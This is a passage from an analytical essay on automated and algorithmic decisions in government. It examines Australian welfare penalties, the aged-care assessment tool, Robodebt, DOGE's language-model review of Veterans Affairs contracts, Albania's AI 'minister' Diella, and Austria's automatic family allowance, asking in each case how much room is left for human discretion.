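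The department's Secretary later described the commitment more narrowly. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan (2026) said the government would ensure human involvement in key parts of the process, and the proper use of discretion, "where required by law", so it is important that the department now classifies each power correctly. He expected the cancellations for persistent failures to resume in the first quarter of 2027.

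The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations says two other powers returned earlier, on 26 October 2026. The first cancels payments to people who do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks of being told to, and the second suspends payments to people who refuse suitable work. The first affects far more people than the power the Ombudsman examined in his first report. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, says more than 80,000 payments ended under these rules in one year before the pause.

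Duggan had made the restart depend on successful software tests and better guidance for officials. Welfare groups replied that the department had not shown how its new processes would prevent unlawful decisions. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports their fear that people could be left without money for food or rent. The department could answer part of this criticism by publishing the test cases and their results.

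The 2022 Act that changed "must" to "may" also required the Secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, covering matters such as natural justice and freedom from bias. More than four years later, the Framework was still a draft, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations was considering responses from a public consultation on it.

### Aged-care classifications that assessors cannot change

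The Australian government deliberately prevented aged care assessors from changing a computer's result, whereas no one at the employment department intended to remove a discretion.

Support at Home, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for services that help older people stay in their own homes. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. According to Aged Care Insite, the questions cover physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs, and urgency. An algorithm then turns the answers into a classification, which determines how much funding the person can get.

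In law, a person still makes this decision. Officials called assessment delegates approve access to services and decide the classification, according to an email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). But they have to follow the criteria, methods or procedures that the rules prescribe. A delegate who thinks the result is too low therefore cannot change it, even though the decision is made in her name.

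The government decided before the 2024–25 budget, more than a year before the programme began, to remove the assessors' override, a Senate inquiry heard, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Assessors had expected to keep it. HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, reports that Lynda Henderson, a consultant on the working group that helped design the tool, regarded the final system as a betrayal of what the group had intended. Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that officials also told the inquiry they had neither audited the final algorithm nor consulted anyone on it.

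Suppose an 84-year-old man can wash, dress and cook only because a neighbour comes in twice a day, and the neighbour is moving away next month. The assessor can write this in her notes, but if no scored question covers it, the notes will not affect his classification.

### How strong the evidence of wrong classifications is

Assessors who met the applicants have said that some results were plainly too low. One who resigned in protest likened the process to "Russian roulette" (HelloCare, 2026). HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that the system had attracted hundreds of complaints by April 2026. Requests for review rose nearly sixfold, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*.

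This is good evidence of a problem but does not establish how often the algorithm is wrong. People complain about getting too little but hardly ever about getting too much. A new programme will also produce more requests for review while people learn how it works. Assessors may be right about individual applicants and still be more generous on average than the government's budget allows.

The department could measure the error by having two clinicians each reclassify the same 300 people blind. If the clinicians agreed in 270 cases and the algorithm gave a lower classification in 60 of those, the department would have a serious problem. If they agreed in only 150, their judgement would be a weaker standard than critics suggest. Without an audit, neither the government nor its critics can know which is closer to the truth.

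### The government's defence and the changes in 2026

In February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, 2026). Rae said the algorithm does not replace assessors (HelloCare, *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors*, 2026), but workers disagreed.

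Rae is right about much of the assessment. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) covers triage, using the tool in an assessment and writing a support plan, all of which need a skilled person. But his answer doesn't address the classification, where the assessor supplies the inputs and the algorithm determines the output. The Medical Republic reports that Senator David Pocock asked officials at the inquiry what assessors are for if they cannot override the result and their written observations don't count.

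The better argument for a fixed algorithm is consistency. Two people with the same needs should get the same funding whichever assessor visits them, and the American asylum figures show how far officials can differ. An unlimited override might bring that variation back and make the programme's cost hard to predict. But the government could have kept a limited override, requiring the assessor to give written reasons and a second clinician to confirm them, and publishing how often each assessment organisation used the power.

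In June 2026 the government added a way to escalate a disputed classification but did not restore the override. HelloCare called the change a modest administrative fix. A bill in the Senate would restore human oversight, according to Liao. In July the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) argued for a "preventive reset" of the programme. The Human Rights Commissioner and the Age Discrimination Commissioner have criticised the use of an algorithm, according to *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations.

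The failure here was in the design step. Legal authority for the software is not the main objection, because the government had prescribed the method in rules. The warning sign was on the assessor's screen, where she could record a relevant fact but could not make it affect the result. Assessors working manually would probably have given some people more support, but at a higher cost and with more variation between assessors.

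### Planned disability-support budgets

Official documents establish much less about the planned support budgets in Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme. Under amendments passed in 2024, an assessor reports on a participant's needs, and the agency calculates a budget using a method set in a legislative instrument. This resembles the aged-care arrangement, in which a prescribed calculation follows an interview.

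Staff could not amend the plan under the announced I-CAN model, so it will be important to see whether an official can depart from the result. The 2026 law lets programs make certain evaluative determinations, but this does not by itself establish that a program will set whole budgets. It is also not clear from the statutes how often the budget method will give a person too little. It is therefore too early to call the scheme a failure, but the agency can still learn from aged care by testing the method against clinicians' judgements, and deciding who may depart from it, before people's funding depends on it.

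### Two faults in Robodebt

Critics of the aged-care tool called it "robo aged care" after Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and raised debts against more than 400,000 welfare recipients. Robodebt had two separate faults, and only one concerned the loss of human checking, although the scheme is often described as a case of computers replacing judgement.

The first fault was in the calculation. A person's benefit depended on her income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave her income for the year, so the scheme divided the annual figure evenly across fortnights. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights in which she received benefits. Averaging her annual income of $26,000 gives $1,000 for every fortnight, so the software would wrongly treat her as having failed to report $13,000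 while she was on benefits.

Raising a debt from averaged income was unlawful, because an average is not evidence of what a person earned in a particular fortnight. An official who checked the division by hand and signed every letter would have raised the same unlawful debt. Government lawyers had warned about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began.

The second fault was that Robodebt removed the people who might have looked for better evidence. Officials had previously contacted employers for payroll records in many cases, and this woman's records would have cleared her. Under Robodebt, she had to find old payslips herself. The royal commission, quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, concluded that removing "the human element" was a key factor in the harm. Officials had sometimes used averages too, but working manually they could not have sent out mistaken debts at nearly the same rate.

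If an agency had fixed only the second fault, by having someone approve each letter, the scheme would still have been unlawful. Cancelling a jobseeker's payment as a penalty, by contrast, could have been lawful if an official had considered whether to do it.

### A contract tool at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

The Australian systems all applied written rules. In 2025 Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), gave a language model the much more open question of whether contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs were worth keeping. DOGE was a team that President Trump had set up to cut federal spending. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and other services for former members of the armed forces.

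Lavingia wrote a program that fed contracts to the model and labelled those the department could cancel as "munchable". According to the news organisation ProPublica, he told the model to flag anything that was not "directly supporting patient care". The model flagged a contract for internet service. A hospital cannot work without an internet connection, but someone reading the instruction literally could conclude that a connection does not directly support patient care.

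The department said it was reviewing all of its 76,000 contracts to make sure that each one benefited veterans and was a good use of taxpayers' money, according to a ProPublica article that Truthout republished. The internet contract easily passes that test. Lavingia had replaced this broad public-interest question with a narrower one, much as an earlier Australian minister's instructions had replaced the public interest with "unique or exceptional" circumstances. A better model might have accounted for hospitals' need for the internet, but it still could not have determined how the department wanted to weigh research or staff training against savings.

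The model also read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, according to The Independent's *DOGE used flawed AI tool to 'munch' Veteran Affairs contracts, report claims*. That is roughly three or four pages, which may not reach the description of the work if a contract opens with definitions and standard clauses.

The team had 30 days to carry out the president's order to review contracts, and Lavingia finished his first version on his second day. He told ProPublica that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in that time. A manual review would have been hard but perhaps possible, since 76,000 contracts at 20 minutes each would take about 25,000 hours, or a month's work for 160 people. The reviewers would also have needed to know what each hospital used the contract for.

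### Who cancelled the contracts

The program did not cancel contracts itself. Lavingia told ProPublica that he passed the list to department employees, with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and that no contract ended "without human review". The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the process as careful and also said that staff had reviewed everything on the list, according to ProPublica.

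Many employees, however, told ProPublica that the process was so opaque that they could not tell who had made the final decision to end a particular contract. Somebody may still have looked at every flagged contract, while the people who relied on the contracts had no way to find out who that was or make their case.

It is also unclear how many cancellations the tool caused. The Independent wrote that it had led to hundreds, but the department was also cutting contracts for other reasons, and a contract on the list was not necessarily cancelled because of the model's label. ProPublica reported that the affected work included blood-sample analysis by Columbia University for a research project and help with assessing and improving nursing care. Democrats in Congress asked for more information to judge whether the cuts had put veterans' well-being at risk.

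The design failed first, because the test was too narrow and the contracts were shortened. The evidence on human review is less certain, but a review that leaves staff unable to identify the decision-maker would fail most of the tests of meaningful involvement. Anyone who found internet service on a list of dispensable contracts should have stopped and checked the instruction. In a manual review, a hospital manager would almost certainly have kept the internet contract. She might still have lost the research contract, since an order to cut spending within 30 days also puts pressure on human reviewers.

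### Albania's virtual minister

Officials at Veterans Affairs at least kept the formal power to decide. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named Diella, an AI virtual assistant, as minister for public procurement and said that it would make government tenders free of corruption.

Diella had already been helping people obtain documents through e-Albania, the government's website for public services, since early 2025. Choosing the winner of a road contract is different because, although a program can compare prices, somebody has to judge whether the cheapest bidder can finish the road and how much a longer guarantee is worth.

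Diella's title did not make clear who would make those judgements. The president's decree made a human politician, Rama, legally responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Reuters reported at the time that the government had given no details of human oversight. Diella's avatar later addressed parliament, where the opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. The appointment is evidence of what the government hoped to do, but none of this established that a language model had chosen a winning bid.

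Rama was responding to a long history of corruption in Albanian procurement, and officials who can be bribed weaken the case for human discretion. But people still write the tender's specifications, choose the scoring criteria and give the model its instructions. A corrupt official could require experience that only one company has, and a program that applied the requirement correctly would select that company every time. In December 2025 Albanian prosecutors were investigating suspected tender-rigging by leaders of the state agency that had developed Diella. The allegations concerned people rather than Diella's output, but they illustrate how little a program that can't be bribed helps when the people around it are corrupt.

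Albania's plan to have software award public contracts was weak on legal authority and responsibility, and the announcement did not explain how people would oversee the software. If officials had made the awards, some might have taken bribes, but a losing bidder could have demanded their reasons and a prosecutor could have questioned them. Albania could keep those advantages and still use software to publish every bid, check the arithmetic and flag tenders with only one bidder.

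### A family payment without an application

Automation has worked much better where the state already holds the facts and the law fixes the answer. Since May 2015, most parents of babies born in Austria have not had to apply for family allowance. The registry office records the birth, and the tax authorities receive the data. A program then checks from the records whether the parents are entitled to the payment. If they are, they get a letter and the money. If something is missing, such as a bank account number, they are asked for it by letter.

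The amount depends on the child's age and the number of children in the family, so an official with a calculator would reach the same figure. The official would take longer, and some parents would apply late or not at all. A missing record leads to a question instead of a refusal, so the program's most likely failure is a delay that the parents can notice and correct.

Even this payment involves some judgement. The family's life has to be centred in Austria, which may be hard to decide if one parent works in Vienna and the other lives with an older child in Bratislava. An official needs to look at those parents' circumstances, but has no such judgement to make about a couple who both live and work in Graz. The scheme still needs checks after the first payment, because a family that moves abroad may go on receiving money that it later has to repay.
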